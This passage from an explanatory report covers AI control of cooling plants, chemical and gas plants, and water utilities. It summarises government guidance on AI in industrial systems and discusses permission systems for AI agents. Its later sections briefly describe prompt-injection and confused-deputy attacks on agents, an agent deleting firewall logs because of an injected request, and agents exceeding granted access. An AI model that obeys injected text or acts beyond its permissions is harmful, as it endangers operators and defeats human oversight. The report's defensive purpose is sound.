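Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it might have, and accepted smaller savings in return.

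Cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level when the AI took over and about 30% better nine months later. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes at the same sites. Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving, made in 2016, drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators could save. On safety, Gamble and Gao call the system dependable but don't report the number of failovers or constraint violations.

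### Choosing the cheapest permitted setting

The AI solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose the setting *a* with the lowest E(*s*, *a*), subject to cᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ uᵢ for every constraint *i*

Here *s* is the current set of sensor readings, E is the predicted energy use, cᵢ is the predicted value of something the operators want to limit, such as a water temperature, and uᵢ is its limit.

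*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in more detail. The system uses ten neural networks trained on the same data. It adds the spread of their predictions to the average to get a fairly pessimistic estimate, and accepts a setting only if that estimate is within the limit.

Suppose a plant must keep its supply water at 7.0°C or below, and the AI is comparing four settings. The numbers are invented.

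| Setting | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Spread | Temperature plus spread | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 kW | 6.0°C | 0.2°C | 6.2°C | Yes |
| B | 460 kW | 6.5°C | 0.3°C | 6.8°C | Yes |
| C | 430 kW | 6.8°C | 0.5°C | 7.3°C | No |
| D | 400 kW | 7.6°C | 0.2°C | 7.8°C | No |

The AI chooses B, which uses 8% less power than A. D would use the least power, but it would break the limit. C would probably stay within the limit, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much for the AI to rely on them. If the limit were 6.0°C, no setting would pass, and the AI would have to hand control back to the old system.

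Engineers could instead penalize the AI for breaking the limit and let it weigh the penalty against the energy saved. But if the penalty were worth only 20 kW, D would score 420 kW and the AI would choose it. Luo and colleagues filter settings instead, partly because they found it very hard to get suitable penalty values for their constraints. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had a separate step correct its unsafe choices. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that relied on penalties.

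If operators allow chiller settings only between about 4°C and 11°C, the filter can ensure that no command falls outside that range. It can't guarantee a limit on the resulting water temperature, because that depends on a prediction, which the weather or a sudden rise in demand can make wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore guaranteed only the limits on settings.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

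Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested their system at two sites: a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and another serving a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions score best by observing their results. The system could adjust 12 things, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. It had to meet 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on their results, and every five minutes it compared about 100,000 permitted combinations.

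The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Under the AI, the cooling plants used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. The AI stayed within the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

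These trials are much better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures. The engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the developers ran the trials themselves, between the cooler and warmer seasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats them as two field experiments, not as proof that the method works widely.

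The AI saved the least energy in hot weather and under heavy load, because it had fewer options when the equipment was running near capacity. A cautious operator could therefore switch the AI off during a heatwave, when a cooling failure would do the most harm, and lose little of the savings.

Because the conventional controller had kept reusing many of the same settings, the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions alone. The team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when one chiller ran instead of two. They also trained the networks only on data from the AI's own days in control, although there was about ten times as much from the conventional controller. To produce varied data, the AI tried a promising but uncertain setting in 5% of its decisions. These experiments ran on a live plant,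 but the settings still had to pass the same filters.

The constraints were also difficult to write. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted settings, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The team worked with Trane to relax them. This kind of debugging tends to loosen the constraints more than it tightens them, because the AI gets stuck or keeps breaking a limit that is too tight, but there is no such warning when a limit is missing.

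Some decisions stayed outside the AI's control. Turning chillers on and off too often is bad for them, so each chiller could be switched only once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and the team used fixed rules to decide how many chillers should run. The team also didn't let the AI choose the order in which chillers were rotated, because the effects of that choice take weeks to appear.

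### Returning control to the old system

In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the conventional controller was in control by default. The AI could send recommendations at any time, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a setting. The developers and Trane could also turn the AI off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

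A fallback has to be able to run the plant as it is now. The two controllers alternated daily, so the team saw the fallback working every other day. In normal service, an operator might leave the fallback unused for years, while the equipment changes and the staff forget how to run the plant with it. Using the fallback one day a month would give up about 3% of the AI's savings and reveal many of these problems. Government agencies also asked for fallbacks in their 2025 principles for industrial AI.

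If the AI has been running the plant near a limit, an abrupt return to the old settings could itself cause a disturbance, so Google included smooth transfer among its safeguards. An operator should test what happens when the AI stops sending settings, as well as when someone switches it off.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced a trial in which AI controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. The AI adjusted valves to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Existing automatic controls could not do this, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

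Yokogawa's AI had more direct control than the one in the commercial buildings, which only gave conventional controllers a target to follow. The companies prepared for this in stages:

- They trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design information.
- They checked its decisions against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
- They ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
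- They connected it to the real valves through the plant's existing control system, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

The plant kept its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown equipment. Both could act even if the AI's instructions were wrong. The project took 18 months.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for controlling liquid cooling, sets out a similar path to live use. That path includes a "shadow mode", in which the AI makes decisions from live data and the software records them without carrying them out. Shadow mode can expose strange decisions safely, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them, so the first days of real control still need close supervision.

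In March 2023, after the trial had continued for almost a year, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and kept working through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C. The same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant. The steam figure covers only steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, and the announcement doesn't describe a controlled comparison like the one Luo and colleagues ran.

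The fallback here is weaker than Google's because conventional automation could not run this part of the column, so a person has to take over when the AI fails. Masataka Masutani, JSR's general manager of production technology, described a shortage of people to replace the ageing staff who keep such plants safe. Yokogawa says the AI relieves experienced operators of round-the-clock manual control, but a plant that stops training such operators will eventually lose its fallback.

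### What these systems control in 2025 and 2026

Similar systems now run larger and faster equipment. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI controllers were jointly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction that again began with simulator training and kept the plant's existing safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. Yokogawa calls the controllers "agents", but they adjust a process and don't have the open-ended software tools of a coding agent.

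*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2,000-hour test of a controller in a commercial data centre. The controller set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, or 22 values in a room with 11 units. The paper reports that it cut energy use by 14–21% without breaking any safety or operational constraint. The controller learned from past records instead of experimenting on the live plant. Its training penalised high temperatures, so penalties can work when engineers choose them well.

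The most demanding use is in data centres built for AI, where thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 account, instead predicts the heat from the chips' power draw. The company says this cut the delay to under ten seconds and made temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller. CoreWeave, an AI data-centre operator, is extending the system across its liquid-cooled equipment.

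Phaidra wants operators to use this faster response to run their coolant warmer, which would save energy, but operators had kept it cold as a safety margin. If the AI failed while the coolant was warmer, the conventional controller would take over with the same delay of several minutes and a smaller safety margin. The chips slow down to protect themselves, so the first effect would probably be lost computing time rather than damage. An operator should still test the fallback at the new temperature before relying on it.

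NVIDIA (2026) uses preset policies to handle coolant leaks. Depending on where the leak is and how many devices it affects, the software can stop computing jobs, isolate machines and have the building's systems control power and valves. Preset policies suit rare emergencies because operators can check them in advance, whereas a learning system would have few examples to learn from.

Other companies want AI to coordinate more of a building. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes a Honeywell product whose agents simulate scenarios and coordinate actions across several systems, with a pilot at an NVIDIA campus. The more systems an agent can act on, the harder it is for engineers to list every safe combination of actions.

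Most data-centre operators are still cautious about giving AI control. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% would let AI control settings such as cooling targets within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025. Only 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey didn't specify the type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots.

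### Why fixed limits work for cooling

A cooling controller has few possible actions, so engineers can list a dozen settings, give each a permitted range and predict what most combinations will do. They could not do this for PocketOS's coding agent, which could write any command. A cooling controller that reads only numbers is also safe from instructions hidden in text, although an attacker who falsified the sensor readings could still mislead it.

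The limits, such as a maximum water temperature, are also easy to measure. No instrument can measure a limit that depends on what someone wants, such as deleting a database only when its owner wants it deleted.

Temperatures in a cooling plant usually change slowly enough for operators or monitoring software to catch an error. An AI that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is bad, the plant will get about ten bad settings a year. But the permitted ranges limit how bad each one can be, and operators or software may correct it before a large volume of cold water has warmed much. The old controls can then keep the building cool while engineers look for the cause.

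### Where the design would fail

A faulty sensor can defeat several safeguards at once. In the worked example, suppose the thermometer reads 1°C too low and the networks have learned from its readings. They predict 6.6°C for setting D, or 6.8°C with the spread, so the AI chooses it. If the local control system and the monitoring use the same thermometer, they both accept the setting although the water is actually at 7.6°C. Adding a second thermometer would help, unlike adding another check of the same reading.

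Luo and colleagues saw their AI adapt to a sensor error. A chiller's own sensor read about 1°C higher than the main supply sensor, so the AI raised the chiller's setting to compensate. This saved energy because the main sensor defined the limit. If the main sensor had been wrong, the same adjustment would have made the water too warm. In the Uptime survey, over 90% of operators were at least mostly confident that their data was accurate, but Donnellan and colleagues warn that errors could have severe consequences once AI depends on that data.

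An omitted constraint can be just as harmful. Without the two-hour rule, an AI rewarded only for saving energy might switch a chiller on and off repeatedly and wear it out. An experienced operator would avoid this without a written rule. Two separate checks won't catch the omission if the same people wrote both lists and forgot the same limit.

Plants also drift away from the conditions the AI learned from. Dirt and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient over months, and cleaning the chillers or recalibrating a sensor changes the data suddenly. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day to keep up, but this means the version in control today is different from the one engineers tested last month. A fixed model, like the one ENEOS Materials kept after its maintenance shutdown, is easier to test but may gradually become wrong. Either way, the operator has to keep comparing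 predictions with what the plant does.

An electricity grid would be much harder to control than a cooling plant. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines almost at once and may overload them. If a controller acts every five minutes, several lines could shut down between its decisions. The AI in *Grid-Agent* could reverse a bad change on a simulated grid, but a real operator can't undo a blackout by restoring the previous setting.

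A grid would also need many more constraints, because it has to stay safe when parts of it fail. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs of failures, and a setting that is safe now may be unsafe after one of them. An AI system could still propose a power station's output hours ahead, when operators have time to check the plan against the most likely failures. The automatic protection that disconnects a faulty line would have to work without waiting for the AI.

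## The 2025 government principles for AI in industrial control systems

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which proposes limits on AI in industrial plants. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and first advises operators to consider whether an established tool would do the job without AI. Most of the advice is sound, but it relies too much on human supervision for equipment that acts quickly, and operators don't have to follow it.

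### The Purdue model in a water utility

The Purdue model sorts an industrial company's devices and networks into levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process up to office systems. The table shows these levels for a water utility, with examples of the AI uses that the agencies list for each.

| Level | In a water utility | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow meters, chlorine sensors, pumps and valves | Supplying readings to train models |
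| 1: local controllers | A controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The screens from which operators run one treatment process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The database of past readings for the whole treatment works | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
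| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing and email | Improving office work, analysing exported plant data and detecting attacks |

Predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast a value or flag something unusual, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies are describing common practice and don't forbid language models at lower levels.

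Keeping language models in the office limits what an attacker can reach through them, though. Emails and web pages from strangers arrive at levels 4 and 5, and a hidden instruction in one of them could redirect a language model, as in the tests of OpenClaw. If the model can open only billing records, the attacker can reach only those records, but if the utility also gives it a login to the control screens at level 2, the attacker could reach the pumps by sending an email.

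A utility may also acquire AI without deciding to, because some manufacturers now build it into industrial devices. These devices may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to ask where the models run and to require the vendor to warn them if it finds that its AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. They also recommend that the contract let the operator switch off the AI features.

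### The main limits and the reasons for them

The firmest limit is on the use of AI for physical safety. CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can generate plausible but false data. In a water treatment plant, a safety decision might be whether to shut off the chlorine gas when a leak detector reads high. A conventional safety function shuts it off whenever the reading crosses a threshold. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so it could respond differently to the same reading on different days.

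That wording leaves a gap when an operator makes the decision but relies on a language model's summary of the readings. The model has not made the decision, but a reading it invented could still lead the operator to the wrong choice. The agencies recognise the danger of false information reaching decision makers. To avoid it, an operator should check the instrument before making a safety decision, whatever the summary says.

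The agencies also tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (the delay between a reading and the response to it). Latency makes more sense as a reason to have slow AI give advice while conventional controllers run the fast parts of the process, since adding a person makes a slow system slower.

"Limit" is also vague, because the agencies don't specify which processes AI may control alone or for how long. The AI in Google's data centres changed settings every five minutes without anyone approving each change, and readers could disagree about whether that is acceptable. The International Society of Automation (2025) wanted "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems, especially in energy. Such criteria would be easier for operators to apply and for inspectors to check.

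Plants should send data out without giving the AI system a standing connection in. A waterworks could copy its readings every minute to a server outside the control network, where the AI would read them. An attacker who took over the AI, or the company hosting it, would have no open connection to the pumps but could still send the operators false recommendations.

The drawback of this design is that an AI system that only receives data can't change settings, so someone at the plant has to enter its recommendations. Google's AI ran in the cloud and sent settings into the data centres, which requires an inbound route. The agencies only "prefer" one-way designs, so such a system would not break their advice outright. A plant that used one could keep much of the protection by running the AI on site, or by accepting only a few numbers from outside and rejecting any that aren't within fixed ranges.

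Operators should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a water utility might switch back to its old pump schedule whenever the AI's demand forecast is off by more than 15% for three hours. It should choose that number in advance, because staff used to 10% errors may tolerate 15% and later 20%. It should also test the old schedule regularly, as the trials in commercial buildings did with their conventional controller.

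In one of their less prominent recommendations, the agencies advise operators to log an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from any normal user's or machine's. This would have helped in the dispute over Kiro at Amazon. Several of the same agencies addressed AI identities and permissions again in their May 2026 advice on agents.

### Drift and the loss of manual skill

As in the cooling plants, a model can drift, or become less accurate as conditions change. Suppose a water utility trains a model to find leaks by looking for unusually high flow at night. If a new factory starts a night shift, the model will report leaks that don't exist. If a large customer closes, a real leak may only raise the flow back to its old level, and the model will miss it.

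The agencies recommend watching for drift and updating models with new plant data. But as with the daily retraining in the commercial buildings, each update needs checking, and an attacker who can alter the new data can influence what the model learns. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on two possible uses of AI, recommends assessing what each change affects and then deciding how much to retest. This compromise is reasonable because repeating every test after every small change would discourage operators from making useful corrections.

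Operators can also lose the skill of running the plant by hand, and more reliable AI makes this worse. If the AI needs a manual takeover once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every ten years, and some operators will never have done it. If the AI improves and needs a takeover only once in ten years, each crew will face one about every 50 years, which is longer than most careers.

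Operators who forget how the process works are less able to supervise the AI or take over from it, which weakens two of the agencies' limits. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. They don't specify how often crews should run the plant manually. One manual shift per crew every month would give each operator far more practice than waiting for failures.

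### Why most alarms can be false

The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. They also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

Suppose one in 1,000 checks on a utility's pumps coincides with a real fault. A model detects 99% of the faults, but also raises an alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks:

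- There are 100 real faults, and the model detects 99 of them.
- There are 99,900 checks without a fault, and the model raises 1,998 false alarms.
- Of the 2,097 alarms, 99 are real, or about 4.7%.

A utility that runs 1,000 checks a day would get about 21 alarms a day, 20 of them false. After a month, the staff would have seen about 600 false alarms and could reasonably expect the next one to be false too. They might then ignore a real one, so the 99% detection rate would give little protection.

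Catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. The agencies give a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. They require its erroneous alarms to be "rare" but give no number. A buyer who wants at least half the alarms to be real needs a false-alarm rate no higher than the rate of real faults.

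A second sensor can also help. If it checks every alarm with the same error rates as the model, and its errors are independent of the model's, about 71% of the confirmed alarms will be real. The two checks together would miss two faults in 100 instead of one. But if a dip in the power supply disturbs both sensors at once, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

An operator can also make the model less sensitive, but then it will miss more faults. ONR discusses this trade-off for a system that would inspect radiographs (X-ray-type images) of welds in nuclear equipment. The AI would flag images with actionable defects and clear the rest. A human radiographer would review all the flagged images but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects, the current industry standard.

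Suppose one weld in 100 has such a defect and the AI finds 90% of them. In 10,000 welds, it would clear ten defective ones. A radiographer who rechecked a random 5% of the cleared images would see, on average, 0.5 of those ten. Sampling can reveal a high miss rate, but it will not find most of the individual faults, so ONR expects operators to consider other ways of dealing with missed defects.

### When events outrun the operator

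Human supervision works only if people can notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. The agencies concede that when AI directly influences control, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". How often that happens depends on the equipment.

Suppose an AI system wrongly stops the pumps that fill a water tank. If the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres above its minimum level and customers use 500 an hour, the operators have two hours to restart the pumps. An operator who takes ten minutes to notice the alarm and another 20 to find the cause still has 90 minutes left.

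Now suppose the AI closes a valve at the end of a 2-kilometre main in which water is flowing at 1 metre per second. Stopping the water sends a pressure wave up the pipe at about 1,000 metres per second, and the wave takes four seconds to travel to the far end and back. If the valve shuts faster than that, the rise in pressure is roughly:

water density × wave speed × change in flow speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar

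That could burst an old pipe. No operator could read an alarm and reopen the valve within four seconds. A motor that always takes at least a minute to close the valve would keep the pressure rise below 1 bar if the flow falls steadily, whatever the AI commands. The slower motor is better protection than a supervisor, and no one has to monitor it.

Requiring approval before each action means operators don't have to rush to stop a bad one, but it also gives them many requests to check. An AI that proposes new settings every five minutes makes 96 requests in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who has approved 95 sensible ones may not look closely at the last. ONR lists attention, fatigue and urgent handovers among the difficulties of human oversight, and too much trust in the AI as a cause of errors.

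The agencies suggest a more selective approach for AI that rewrites control logic, in which a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers human intervention. The water utility could let AI adjust the speed of running pumps within a range but require approval to start or stop one. The operator would then get a few requests a day instead of 288 and would have more reason to think about each.

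This arrangement may fail in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI designed for familiar kinds of uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions in its training. People are often too slow to respond to these failures. Operators therefore need conventional protection that works without the AI or a person, such as a relief valve on the water main.

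### What regulators have required

The December principles are voluntary, and the agencies state that the document imposes no requirements. An operator who ignores the principles faces no penalty under them, though a regulator or insurer could still ask for an explanation. The agencies also acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial plants, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards those plants require.

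New York State began an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September 2026, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies for it. The state's Public Service Commission plans to compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. This could make utilities more likely to follow voluntary advice, since a utility with a weak policy would have to explain it to its regulator.

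The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the country. A regulator needs an inventory of AI systems to set sensible limits on what AI may control, although the inventory does not itself impose any. The regulator should ask utilities to record each system's Purdue level and whether the system can change settings, because an entry that says only "AI for pumps" could mean a maintenance forecast or direct control.

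The known uses in New York are mostly advisory. They include predicting outages and electricity use, and analysing drone images of vegetation. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, takes a similar approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give its operators real-time recommendations. The federal government wants AI to do more than advise. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations as well as to support operators.

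*FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that federal energy regulators ordered binding grid reliability standards connected with AI in July 2026. But the order concerns data centres as large users of electricity. A data centre that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid whether or not grid operators use AI, so the order does not resolve the questions about control rooms in the December principles.

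Nuclear regulators have examined individual uses in more detail. The regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the principles cover how to manage AI based on its autonomy and the consequences of a failure. That approach makes more sense than one rule for all AI, because a model that only reports on a reactor's cooling pumps needs different limits from one that can stop them.

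ONR (2026) concluded that Britain's existing rules suit AI because they set safety goals and leave operators to show how they will meet them. Its findings come from workshops on image-recognition systems and are not a formal regulatory position. They also provide little information about language models or AI that controls a reactor. ONR found few AI systems in operation at nuclear sites, and especially few in safety-related roles, so there is little operating experience.

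One of the systems it examined would sort nuclear waste. The AI picks out particular items by sight, and a separate detector without AI measures their radioactivity. Because the detector doesn't rely on images, an image that causes the AI to make a mistake should not affect the detector's reading. The AI detects items with about 80% accuracy, while the existing manual process makes no errors in where it sends the waste. ONR would let operators start with strict controls and relax some of them once experience shows that they are unnecessary.

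Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency on AI that would detect anomalies in live reactor data. Regulators, plant operators and technologists considered using such a system to justify running closer to a plant's limits. They insisted on several different barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics-based model. They also concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself was not enough for uses with serious safety consequences, since a plausible explanation can still rest on a faulty sensor.

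### Dependence on a few suppliers

The December principles mostly address individual plants, while Pendleton and colleagues consider what happens when many operators depend on the same companies. In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for core operations, and that AI investment is concentrated in a handful of private companies. They also warn that AI may gradually replace staff, and that people will then have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Both concerns bear directly on the principles, since a utility that has cut its night shift cannot easily restore human oversight.

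Adoption is growing, but AI's importance varies widely between uses. Losing a model for a week is an inconvenience if it plans tree-cutting, but could leave customers without water if it controls pumps. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, also argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring its effects on their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so his view of the urgency deserves some caution. Inventories like New York's would be better evidence of how much control operators have given AI.

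A shared supplier increases the harm from outages even if it fails no more often than separate suppliers would. Suppose 100 utilities each lose their AI for one day a year. If they had separate suppliers that failed independently, no utility would be affected on most days, and five would almost never lose their AI on the same day. If they all used one supplier, all 100 could lose it together. Each utility would still lose its AI for an average of one day a year, but neighbouring utilities could no longer lend each other staff, and the supplier would have to help all 100 urgently at once.

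Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI data centres themselves depend on electricity, water and communications. A power cut could therefore disable an AI system that the grid operator is using to restore power. Backup generators and a distant second data centre reduce that risk. An operator should also make sure the fallback doesn't need the same cloud company or internet connection as the AI, or one outage could disable both.

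They want governments and businesses to apply established practices for making new technology resilient before AI becomes too expensive to remove or correct. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the authors, more specifically recommends mapping the systems on which AI depends, strengthening them, and testing whether one failure spreads. A water utility could do this on a small scale by listing its AI suppliers, checking that staff can run the plant without each one, and then disconnecting each for a day.

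The paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still face. The comparison is a persuasive argument against delay, since operators can't easily redesign long-lived industrial equipment once it is running. It is less helpful for choosing precise limits, because engineers have much less experience with AI in control rooms than with older automation. ONR's approach of starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence arrives would deal with both problems, provided the operator keeps enough trained staff to take over from the AI.

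## Permission systems for AI agents and the 2026 government advice on them

The December 2025 principles deal with industrial plants. On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published wider advice on agents built on language models. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Engineers now have working systems that restrict an agent's access in this way. But companies use agents for riskier or more sensitive work than the advice allows, and the agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

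### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Category | Scenario | A limit the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | Only the permissions the task needs |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks from when it started, after an attacker has taken over one of its add-ons | A new check at every request |
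| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because someone slipped that into the request | Human review before any log is deleted |
| Structural | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system overloads, then accept invented results as true | Limits on resource use and a list of approved tools |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | One shared log of what passes between agents |

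Excess permission contributes to at least three of these scenarios, whichever category the agencies put them in. For example, the agencies class the deletion of the firewall logs as a behaviour problem, but the patching agent could delete them only because it had write access to the whole file system. An organisation that starts by limiting permissions will therefore reduce several of the risks at once.

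### The confused deputy

In the purchasing scenario, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

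Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses. An insider can do this without stealing a password. Suppose Tom, a clerk, has no right to approve payments, but the company's AI purchasing agent does. He asks it to approve an invoice so that the supplier will ship today. The payment system checks the agent's credential, which is valid, and pays the invoice.

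Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too, but most accept only a small set of fixed requests, and a programmer can write a check for each. An agent accepts any request in plain language. Through prompt injection, it may also accept one from an email or web page, so someone without an account at the company can misuse it.

The usual remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person behind the request have the right to take it. Tom's request would then fail. This works only if the payment system can identify both the person and the agent.

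### Agent identities and short-lived credentials

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and to be listed on a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. At Amazon, a separate identity would have distinguished Kiro's commands from the engineer's and let the company cut off Kiro without locking out the engineer.

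Credentials should also expire when the job is done. If a nightly job takes 20 minutes and its credential expires when it finishes, the credential is valid for about 1.4% of the day, and a copy left in a file is useless the next morning. The token that PocketOS's agent found would have been harmless if it had expired once Crane finished with his web domains. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing a credential just before the action and authenticating the agent again each time.

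They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as harmless has no reason to request approval for it.

### One request through Microsoft's system

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that puts much of this into practice to control what agents can do to the network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Each request carries a token from the engineer who delegated the work, the agent's identity, and details such as the incident under investigation. The agent can do only what the engineer's rights, its own role and the circumstances all allow. This restriction fixes the problem in the example of Tom's invoice.

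Suppose an engineer asks an agent to investigate a faulty link in a data centre called dc2, and the agent requests the link's status. The system first checks their identities, then applies five layers of permission. This example combines sample rules from the paper.

| Check | Why this request passes | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The engineer's token is current and the agent's identity is valid | A request after the engineer's session has ended |
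| 1. Platform | The requester belongs to the required security group | A request from outside the group |
| 2. Tool | The role includes the service that maps the network | A call to a service that the role doesn't include |
| 3. Function | The role may read a link's status | A change to the network's configuration |
| 4. Parameter | dc2 is on the role's list of three data centres | The same question about dc7 |
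| 5. Context | An incident is open and the request covers one device | A request covering 11 devices, when the limit is ten |

Any layer can refuse the request. The whole process takes 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the system blocks 0.3% of legitimate operations. Most refusals came from the parameter layer, and Malik and colleagues conclude that limits on functions alone are too coarse. An agent allowed to "query devices" without further limits could map the entire network through a series of permitted queries.

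If the agent finds that the link needs a new setting, it can't make the change itself. It passes the job to a playbook, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. A playbook can hold permission to change configurations for up to eight hours. Several people must approve each of the riskiest operations that change production, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

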